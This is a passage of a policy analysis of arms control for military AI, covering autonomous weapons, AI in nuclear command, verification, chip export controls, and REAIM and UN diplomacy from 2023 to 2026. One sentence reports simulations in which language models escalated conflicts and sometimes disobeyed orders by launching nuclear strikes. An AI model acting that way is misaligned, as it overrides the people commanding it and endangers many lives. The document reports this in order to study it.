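In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined cases from ancient bans on poison to New START and concluded that arms control has to be both desirable and feasible to succeed. It is desirable when a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value. Horror includes needless suffering, danger to civilians and the risk of setting off a war or an arms race. Arms control is feasible when the limit is clear, armies can keep to it in wartime, each state can tell whether others are complying, and few states have to agree.

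Failed limits show why these conditions matter. Early maritime law required a submarine to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, but surfacing left it vulnerable to even lightly armed ships. Germany tried to comply in the First World War but eventually stopped. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities until German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. By contrast, the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people has held, partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

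Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit a weapon. They built on work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who also put a weapon's effectiveness first. Watts argues that powerful states often try to restrain weapons that could upset the balance of power, but rarely succeed. His argument gives reason to doubt Tegmark's hope that the leading powers' interest in banning cheap autonomous weapons will produce a lasting ban.

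Fear of retaliation also matters. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

The test explains past cases more easily than it predicts new ones. One could infer from states giving up gas that it had little military value, and then use that low value to explain why they gave it up. A weapon's value also varies from state to state. The superpowers could do without gas because they had nuclear weapons, and the United States gave up most uses of landmines, which Poland now wants. A limit can therefore pass the test for a leading power and fail it for a smaller state.

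Applied to three historical weapons and two uses of AI, the test gives roughly these results:

| Weapon or use | Military value | Perceived horror | Clear limit | Complying and checking | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Extreme | Yes, for states without the bomb | Inspectors can measure nuclear material | All that could build one |
| Chemical weapons | Low for nuclear-armed states, higher for some others | High | Yes | Inspectors can sample chemical plants | Many |
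| Landmines | Highest for a weaker defender | High, because of civilian victims | Yes, though the definition contains exceptions | Members report their stocks | Many |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | High, especially when the enemy jams radio links | Disputed | Not yet | Software is hard to see and easy to change | Many |
| AI in nuclear command | Low for launching, higher for warning | High for launching | Only for launching | Easy to obey, very hard to check | Nine |

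Autonomous weapons aimed at people do badly on nearly every condition. A drone that can find its own target keeps working after jamming cuts it off from its pilot. There is also no rule as simple as "no gas", because governments disagree about how much human control is enough. Scharre and Lamberth advise that bans on new technology focus on a weapon's purpose, as the laser ban does, because technical details soon go out of date. A ban on weapons designed to attack people without a human decision would follow that advice, but software that recognises a truck may need only modest changes to recognise a soldier.

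Limits on AI in nuclear command look easier to agree on. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models escalated conflicts and in some cases disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. Governments would therefore give up little by promising to keep people in charge.

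States would give up more by limiting AI in warning and analysis than by banning automated launch. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command and communications to a wider network in which AI sorts incoming information for commanders. AI Frontiers lists miscalculation and machine speed among the ways AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war, and a ban on automated launch would leave both dangers in place.

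### The nuclear analogy

McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that some specialists think nuclear arms control helps explain competition over AI, while others think it distracts from what is new about the technology. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2019 that the nuclear record still offers useful lessons. One is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Another is that organised groups of experts, known as epistemic communities, can help bring about arms control.

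The nuclear record only partly supports Maas's argument about norms. NPT members seem to have sought nuclear weapons less often than similar non-members, but the treaty had inspectors and the backing of superpowers willing to threaten their own allies, and a norm on military AI would start without either.

Expert communities had more success with the superpowers than with smaller states. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed ideas that later contributed to limits on nuclear testing and missile defence. Those contacts did not stop India or Israel from building nuclear weapons.

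Maas also warns that many military AI systems will suffer "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex system combine in ways nobody foresaw. He therefore considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. If he is right, smaller states that copied such assurances from the leading powers would be adopting a weak safeguard.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, use nuclear arms control as their main model. They chose it because the dangers are comparable and it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers verifying each other's promises. They want AI researchers to help develop the tools that similar agreements on AI would need.

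Most of the successes cited are agreements between Washington and Moscow, so they show that rivals can limit each other but not that other states will follow. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. During the treaty's three decades, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all developed such missiles, and China built up a large force of them.

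Lamberth and Scharre take a more favourable view of superpower leadership. They write that the United States and the Soviet Union could lead in developing multilateral agreements, which made it easier for other countries to follow, and they mention the treaties on outer space and the seabed. Many countries joined both treaties, but hardly any of them could have put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the ocean floor, so they gave up almost nothing.

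### Software and inspectors

Drawing on Kissinger and Allison, Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. Private companies lead its development, it is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They accept that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest that governments begin by being more open with one another about their military research.

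The hardest problem is inspection. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are learning to interpret neural networks, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest several ways around this. Devices on a weapon could report every change to its software, although a routine update just before a war might then look like cheating. Manufacturers could build the permitted software into chips that nobody can rewrite. Or governments could limit something visible, for example by banning all small armed drones, whether a person or software steers them. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile rather than only those with nuclear warheads.

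A ban on all small armed drones would be much easier to verify than a ban on autonomous ones alone, but it may be the limit that smaller states want least. They would also have to give up drones that a person pilots, which are among the few effective weapons many of them can afford. Limits on AI in nuclear command would be harder to verify than either ban, because a rival cannot see what software a government uses in its bunkers.

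The closest precedent for these difficulties may be the Biological Weapons Convention. Fujimoto and Benz note that biological research involves companies as well as governments, is possible in many countries, and mostly has civilian uses. Decades of talks have not produced a system of inspections. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder still. The Soviet Union's huge secret programme shows how little such a treaty can do about a member determined to cheat.

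Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about one kind of AI. The strongest nuclear verification systems in wide use have had no known major failures, and all of them grew out of weaker ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, for example, governments gave inspectors greater powers. Baker argues that rules on training large models could become about as easy to check as nuclear limits were, because the training takes thousands of specialised chips. Engineers would first have to find ways to inspect those chips without exposing secrets.

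This argument does not extend to a drone whose software runs on a single small chip. It could show who was able to make a large model, but it would not show how an army uses the model after training.

### Controlling supply

Leading powers that cannot persuade smaller states to hold back may be able to deny them the means. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on conditions for selling reactors, fuel and equipment for making bomb material.

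Those controls did not fully stop the technology from spreading. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But designs alone were not enough to make a bomb. Libya bought plans and thousands of parts, and still could not enrich uranium on a useful scale when it gave up its programme in 2003.

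Advanced AI chips are a similar bottleneck, because few companies can make them and those companies rely on American equipment. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, including sales of chips made elsewhere. Lamberth and Scharre point out that such controls can work even if some get through, because a developer needs a very large number of chips to train a leading model.

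In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies getting around the restrictions by renting computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to a qualifying American company.

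These five countries are smaller states, but the rule's stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted, and it does not seem to be about their armies. Nuclear exporters, by contrast, used sales to get restraint from buyers, as Canada did when it made South Korea join the NPT before it could have a reactor. Washington could attach conditions on military AI to its chip sales, which would probably influence more governments than its example would.

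In October 2026 China also proposed limits on exports of 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as automated malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). China's commerce ministry (2026) already requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies while it revises the catalogue.

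The draft leaves much else unrestricted. Foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Xinhua (2026) reported that lightweight versions running on a user's own device would also fall outside the controls, and that open-source releases would get licences almost automatically. Products made with the listed technologies are exempt, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters (2026), so the proposed list would not by itself stop a Chinese company from selling a finished drone that uses AI, though China restricts some drone exports under other rules.

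The superpowers ran their nuclear export controls together, whereas the United States and China have designed their AI controls separately and largely with each other in mind. A smaller state that cannot buy American chips may still be able to use Chinese models. To close that gap, the two powers would have to agree on whom to refuse and why, much as two patrons in the collusion theory have to restrain their clients together. China's draft, however, promises easier technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing initiated.

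Keeping AI from other states also gets harder once a model exists. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Lamberth and Scharre note that open versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months, respectively, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked online. Someone who copies a trained model can use it almost at once, whereas Libya still had years of engineering to do after it obtained stolen designs.

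Drone autonomy is largely outside these controls, because a drone can recognise a vehicle with a small model on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars or less. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given standard in a well-known image recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a fall by a factor of about 4,000. China might have more influence through motors, batteries and cameras, since it makes most of the world's small commercial drones, but several smaller states already build their own.

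### The nearest precedent for each use

Large models and the data centres that train them resemble nuclear technology in that few states can supply them and inspectors could count the chips. A smaller state that plans operations with a model hosted abroad also depends on its supplier, somewhat as Taiwan and South Korea depended on American protection and reactor fuel. If such states accept limits, it will probably be because suppliers demand them. Those demands will be weak if Washington and Beijing compete for customers, or if a good enough model is free to download.

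A promise to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons is more like the ban on biological weapons, because most governments see little use for what they are giving up and nobody can check whether they comply. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states are smaller ones: Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most of the six would probably make this promise whatever the leading powers did.

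North Korea might not follow the leading powers if they refrain from automating nuclear launch. A state with a small arsenal may fear that an enemy will kill its leaders before they can order retaliation. This would give it a reason to adopt automatic launch that a country with missile submarines at sea does not have. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it.

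Autonomous weapons aimed at people are closest to landmines, which also attack without a human decision at the time. Both are cheap, many countries can make them, and they appeal most to an army that expects to be outnumbered. If autonomous weapons follow that precedent, many states in little danger would accept a ban even if the leading powers refused, while states with a threatening neighbour would stay out or leave when the danger grew. A ban on autonomous weapons might hold less well than the mine ban, because armies can destroy a stockpile of mines in front of witnesses but can reinstall deleted software.

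Drones are also more useful to an attacker than mines are, so a threatened state would gain more from its rival's restraint. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to give up these weapons would therefore reassure India, whose rival China would be bound by it, more than Pakistan, which would still be waiting to see what India did.

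## Military AI declarations and votes, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the United States and China have made non-binding promises about how armed forces should use AI, but they have not agreed to give up any weapon that uses it. These promises have dates and lists of supporters, so we can check whether smaller states joined after the leading powers did, and whether they left when the leading powers left.

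### What the leading powers promised

The first version of the American Political Declaration, from February 2023, said that states should keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The revised version, which other governments began to endorse in November 2023, left this out, so supporting it does not commit the 54 states that do so to anything on nuclear command. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that other countries had "previously" received help with training and expertise under the declaration, which suggests that this work had stopped or slowed.

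The Netherlands, which is not a leading power, started the REAIM summits in 2023, and South Korea and Spain hosted the next two. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's document. The United States endorsed the second but China did not, and neither endorsed the third.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (RSIS, 2025). This promise has lasted better than the others. Neither government has withdrawn it, and the agreement that Bessent described in November 2026 would extend it to other military decisions. It also probably requires less of each country than any other promise they have made.

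### Three summits

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsers | 57 | 61 | 35 at the summit, 45 later |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| AI in nuclear command | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |

The Call to Action (REAIM 2023) contains little that a government could break. Its endorsers mostly acknowledged that military AI has benefits and risks, and invited states to write national strategies and principles. They also said they would "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions. The Blueprint added a clause on nuclear weapons and a call for appropriate human involvement in the use of force.

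REAIM's 2026 document, Pathways to Action, is more practical. In it, REAIM invited governments to review the legality of weapons that use AI, keep records that investigators could check after an incident, and write testing requirements into their purchasing rules. It also suggested that each government name an official to coordinate this work. Much of the wording is loose. For example, states should "consider" risk assessments and share information about their policies where this is consistent with national security. Endorsing all three documents would not require a government to cancel any weapons.

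RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that the 2026 text included only two of the five main recommendations from a commission that the REAIM process had set up. The three left out were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

### Who left and who stayed

Fewer states signed the 2026 declaration than supported the 2024 Blueprint. More than 90 states sent representatives to Seoul in 2024 and 61 supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). In Spain in 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Five more had signed by late February, bringing the total to 40.

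The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers of the first document, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers of the third. Only 33 states are on both lists. The 24 that dropped out are the United States, China and 22 smaller states. Another 12 smaller states, including Austria, Ireland, Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine, are only on the 2026 list. The number of smaller states endorsing therefore fell from 55 to 45.

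If smaller states were following the United States out, those that depend on it most for their defence should have been the likeliest to leave. The reverse happened:

| Smaller states that endorsed in 2023 | Number | Also endorsed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Present NATO members | 28 | 21 (75%) |
| Australia, Japan and South Korea | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| All others | 24 | 9 (38%) |

Formal US allies were about twice as likely to stay as other states. Of the eight Arab endorsers, only Morocco stayed. Malaysia, Mongolia, Rwanda, Serbia and Zimbabwe, none of which follows the United States on arms control, also left.

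This comparison is limited because most American allies are also rich democracies whose foreign and defence ministries have staff working on military AI, and many are in the European Union, like the hosts of the first and third summits. They might have stayed for those reasons. The American absence could also have reduced support somewhat in every group. But there is no sign in the lists that dependence on the United States made a state more likely to leave.

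Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania may be exceptions. All four endorsed the 2023 document but not the 2026 one, possibly because they rely heavily on American help to deter Russia. They had also just left, or were about to leave, the landmine treaty, so they may have become wary of anything that looks like a limit on weapons. Neither explanation fits every state near Russia. Finland also left the landmine treaty but endorsed the 2026 document, and Norway and Ukraine endorsed it too.

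China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint seems to have mattered even less. China sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussion, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), but did not support the document. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported that about 30 governments attended without endorsing it. Yet the number of endorsing governments rose from 57 to 61. China's refusal clearly did not start a general retreat, though some earlier endorsers could have dropped out even as the total rose.

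### Other reasons for the fall

Some governments were uncomfortable endorsing the more concrete policies in the 2026 document, Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the summit process, told Reuters. Britain, France, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine all endorsed it, while Yemen and Zimbabwe, whose military AI is less advanced, did not. This suggests that fear for weapons programmes was not the main reason for holding back. Poor states may have declined because they lack the specialists needed to test systems and keep audit records.

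Timing probably played a part. Spain was due to hold the summit in the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks the process lost some momentum because of the delay. The ten endorsements that came after the summit suggest some governments were slow rather than opposed. Some observers also blamed competition from a parallel discussion at the UN General Assembly. RSIS rejects this because the Netherlands and South Korea, which had led the REAIM process, also sponsored the UN resolutions.

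Delegates in Spain also cited tension between the United States and its European allies. Several told Reuters that uncertainty about the alliance made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland, a Danish territory. But Denmark and most other European allies endorsed the document. This explanation would fit almost any list of endorsers, because a quarrel with Washington could make some governments more careful not to annoy it and others more willing to act without it.

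The American absence therefore probably led a few states not to endorse, most plausibly in eastern Europe, but it does little to explain why the others did not. Apart from any example it set, the absence may also have meant that states received less encouragement to sign. American diplomats had sought endorsements for the Political Declaration in 2023 and 2024, but a United States no longer interested in the summits had no reason to encourage others to sign in 2026.

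In February 2026, RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth summit. In June, Kenya announced that it would host one in April 2027 (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). Kenya had not endorsed the 2023 document, which both leading powers endorsed, but it endorsed the 2026 document although neither of them did.

### Rivals on the list

Regional rivals have behaved differently over these documents than over actual weapons.

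| Rivals | Endorsed in 2023 | Endorsed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan and India | Neither | Pakistan only |
| Armenia and Azerbaijan | Both | Armenia only |
| Morocco and Algeria | Morocco only | Morocco only |
| South Korea and North Korea | South Korea only | South Korea only |
| Greece and Türkiye | Both | Both |

Four of the five pairs split in 2026, with one state endorsing the document and the other not. Armenia is the most striking case. It lost a war to Azerbaijan in 2020, when Azerbaijani drones destroyed much of its armour, so it had strong reason to avoid a one-sided limit. Yet it endorsed the document and Azerbaijan did not. Pakistan also endorsed it without India, although Pakistan refused for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless India did.

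When earlier limits required rivals to give up a weapon, each usually wanted the other bound too. The simplest explanation for why Armenia and Pakistan endorsed a REAIM document, while still worrying about their rivals, is that doing so did not weaken them against anyone.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the 2026 summit that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but not wanting to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead. That description fits a ban on autonomous weapons, but not the summit's document, which governments could endorse while continuing to develop the same systems. Greece and Türkiye are a weak example of rivals showing restraint together, because both are NATO members and neither gave up anything that the other could see.

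India's absence is harder to explain by what endorsement required, since the 2026 document would have asked no more of India than of Pakistan, which endorsed it. India's refusal suggests at least that it does not want other states setting even mild standards for its forces. India also did not follow the United States when it took part in 2023.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The same words appear in the Seoul Blueprint (The Readable, *Full statement*, 2024). A promise that began with one leading power and two of its allies thus reached a document that 61 states endorsed.

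The promise did spread, at least in wording. But most endorsers had no nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and France had already made the promise. Of the endorsers that South Korea's foreign ministry named, Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state accepting it for the first time, and it did so without India.

The Blueprint's clause is also wider than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima two months later. "Informing" a decision includes analysing warning data, whereas the Lima agreement covered only the decision itself. China accepted the narrower Lima promise but refused the Blueprint, though it may have done so for other reasons.

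India, Israel and North Korea do not seem to have made a comparable public promise since Lima. Israel could hardly make one without acknowledging its nuclear arsenal, and North Korea's nuclear law leaves room for an automatic strike. India would probably lose little by making the promise, so one would expect it to be the most likely of the three to follow the leading powers' example. It has not yet done so, though two years is a short time.

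In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on the risks of using AI in nuclear command. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The vote does not show that these states intend to automate their nuclear forces, since the United States, Britain and France did not vote for it despite having already promised human control. They seem to have objected to other states setting conditions for their arsenals.

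The vote weakens the leading powers' example. The United States and China had agreed on the principle between themselves, but neither supported it when smaller states asked every nuclear-armed country to address the risk. A government in New Delhi or Islamabad that wants to follow Washington can cite either the agreement with China or the vote as precedent.

The 2026 REAIM document left nuclear weapons out. RSIS finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That cannot be the whole reason, since Britain, France and Pakistan, the three nuclear-armed states on Spain's list, had all endorsed the nuclear clause in Seoul. The drafters may have hoped that a text without the clause would attract more states, but it did not.

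A joint promise by India and Pakistan about military AI would be much better evidence that restraint spreads than either state's endorsement of a summit document. The promise would be impossible to verify, but each government would be making it to the enemy it worries about most. Under a 2005 agreement, the two already warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, so they have experience of nuclear agreements that neither a treaty nor a superpower required.

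### Smaller states move first

Many smaller states asked for more than any leading power had offered. In February 2023, about a week after the United States published its declaration, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration that September, and West African governments did the same in April 2024. American officials opposed a treaty, so these governments were not following the United States.

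These states may have been copying one another, since each declaration built on earlier ones and campaigners worked on all three. Most of them have little prospect of making autonomous weapons, so they give up little by offering their support. But they also have reason to be concerned, because cheap autonomous weapons could reach armed groups and criminal gangs that their police and armies already struggle to contain.

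The United States changed sides in United Nations votes on autonomous weapons, so these votes allow a test that the regional declarations do not. In November 2023 it voted for the first resolution on the subject in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In October 2026 it voted against a later one (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

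| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The American reversal hardly changed the result. Only Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel joined the United States in voting no in 2026, so none of its NATO allies did. The 2023 resolution mainly requested a report on states' views, but the 2026 one went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

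The 2023 vote is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that American support brings other states along. The United States voted for the resolution, but India voted against it, and Israel, Türkiye and China abstained. India, Israel and Türkiye are the kind of well-armed regional powers whose restraint would matter most.

Israel is the state most likely to have followed the American reversal, since it moved from abstaining to voting no. But it had not followed the American yes vote in 2023, and it had its own reasons to dislike a resolution that called for negotiations. Belarus, which depends on Russia, voted no both times, as Russia did. If refusal spreads, it seems to spread to very few states, mainly those that were already reluctant.

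A vote for negotiations is still a weak commitment, because the resolution does not say whether the instrument should be binding, and a government that votes yes can later argue for a weak text. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to the legal news site Jurist, that figure includes states that are only open to negotiating a binding instrument. It is much smaller than 163 and also smaller than the campaign's figure of 130, which covers positions states have taken at any time and in any forum.

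### The Geneva compromise

The CCW's expert group had been drafting elements of a possible agreement since 2023, under instructions that left open whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch chair produced a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 such countries a year later. Support for negotiating from the draft grew by more than two-thirds that year, while the United States was moving away from it.

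All 128 parties accepted a non-binding text in September 2026, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia could accept it because it did not commit them to anything further. The dispute in November was over what to do with the text.

A group of seven smaller states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Egypt also wanted a fixed deadline, even though it has stayed outside the chemical weapons and landmine treaties. An agreement on autonomous weapons may be more attractive to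 Egypt because it would presumably bind Israel too if Israel joined.

The United States wanted voluntary norms instead of a treaty. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Both had earlier said they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations. Their positions differ in theory, since the United States accepts that new guidelines could be useful, but they had the same effect in Geneva.

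China's position is less clear. It has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its later definition of unacceptable weapons covers only those that, among other things, a human cannot switch off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on those terms and keep every system it is likely to build. A smaller state that copied its position could do the same.

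The conference ended with a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an international instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. According to The New Indian Express, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Switzerland called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

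Both judgements are reasonable. The CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003, and two leading powers that opposed a treaty have agreed to help draft a text that might become one. But they gave up very little, because each can still refuse a binding text in 2028. Even a binding text might change less than its supporters hope. Thöni expects the drafters to separate weapons that the laws of war already forbid from those that states may use within some limits, so the weapons that armies most want would probably fall into the second group.

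As long as the United States and Russia are blocking a protocol, other reluctant states do not need to block it themselves, so their real positions may stay hidden. India, Israel and Türkiye, for example, declined to support even the mild resolution of 2023.

If the talks fail in 2028, the states that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW by majority vote, as they did with landmines. There would be enough of them to start, but many would first have to decide whether a treaty is worth having without the countries building most of the weapons. Belgium, one of the seven, has so far focused on getting a mandate from the CCW, and warned in October that failure there would damage confidence in the convention's ability to address modern threats.

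## What smaller states do with military AI

The United States adopted a written rule on autonomous weapons in November 2012, more than ten years before it asked other governments to endorse anything on the subject. If the rule influenced policy in other countries, later documents from their defence ministries should show traces of it. Outsiders have more difficulty seeing what those countries' forces build and use.

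### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, was last revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If a pilot marks a truck and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself, the drone is semi-autonomous.

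The directive requires that all these weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that nobody has to control the weapon by hand. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch it. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and Horowitz (2025) calls it a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive requires a human in the loop.

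The main restraint in US policy on autonomous weapons is a review by senior officials, on top of the usual legal and safety checks. Certain weapons need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence, both before formal development begins and before forces receive them. Developers must test each weapon against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if its software changes how it operates. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for "urgent military need".

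Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons. It is also unclear how much the senior review has restrained anyone. Breaking Defense examined a Pentagon statement implying that either no weapon had yet needed the review or any that did had received a waiver. Later statements were vaguer, and DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews for months without learning which weapons, if any, had gone through them.

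On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order refers to removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, which was due in early September. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to accidents that cause the United States to lose its bases abroad (Gallego (2026)). He also asked whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory.

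The directive covers weapons but not software that only recommends targets, so a state that copied it word for word could still use a system like Lavender without senior review. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

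In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that some Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### What other defence ministries wrote

NATO's principles for military AI are the clearest case of borrowed wording. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and NATO adopted six of its own in October 2021. Both lists require AI systems to be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and both call for a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also use nearly the same words to call for steps to reduce unintended bias. Within two years, American wording had reached the 29 smaller states then in NATO, including Türkiye.

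This is real diffusion, but it was also easy. NATO forces need to work together, much of their equipment is American, and the principles ban nothing. Policies on autonomous weapons themselves differ more:

| State | Date | Position | Compared with the American directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2019 to 2021 | Rejects fully autonomous weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones | Stricter, since the directive bans neither |
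| Britain | 2022 | Rejects weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Equally flexible about what is appropriate, but includes a refusal |
| India | 2024 | Sets principles for testing military AI, such as reliability and transparency | Covers testing but sets no standard for human judgement |

All three came after the American directive, but none follows it closely. France and Britain rule out something the United States allows, so they cannot have copied that part. But these refusals may not restrict them much. For years Britain, for example, defined an autonomous system as one that could understand a commander's broader intentions, which no existing weapon could do.

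Israel has published less about its policy, but in Geneva it speaks of appropriate human judgement, much as the directive does. If it took the idea from the directive, it took the part that leaves a government the most freedom. Some allies have not settled basic points. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies to a commander who approves a strike that AI recommended.

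*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares six countries' approaches to military AI. Student fellows at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House wrote it in April 2026 for the UN's disarmament research institute. It concludes that governments deploy military AI mainly because they worry about falling behind other countries. France, Britain and India are the three smaller states among the six. A French government report warned in 2019 that failing to adopt AI would mean losing an operational advantage. In 2024 France set up an agency to speed up its work on defence AI, and it expects to invest €2 billion in the field by 2030.

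Grantland and colleagues found that Indian planners want AI mainly to cope with China and Pakistan, which they believe are also adopting it. More than a hundred Indian defence projects use AI, and many are already in operation. Indian commanders say people remain responsible for lethal decisions, but the government opposes a categorical ban because it wants to keep its options open.

The study is preliminary and relies on official documents and press reports, so it is better evidence of governments' stated reasons than of their actual motives. Its conclusion that China stayed out of the 2026 REAIM document because the United States did is doubtful, since China had already refused the 2024 document, which the United States endorsed.

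### Weapons and the rivals behind them

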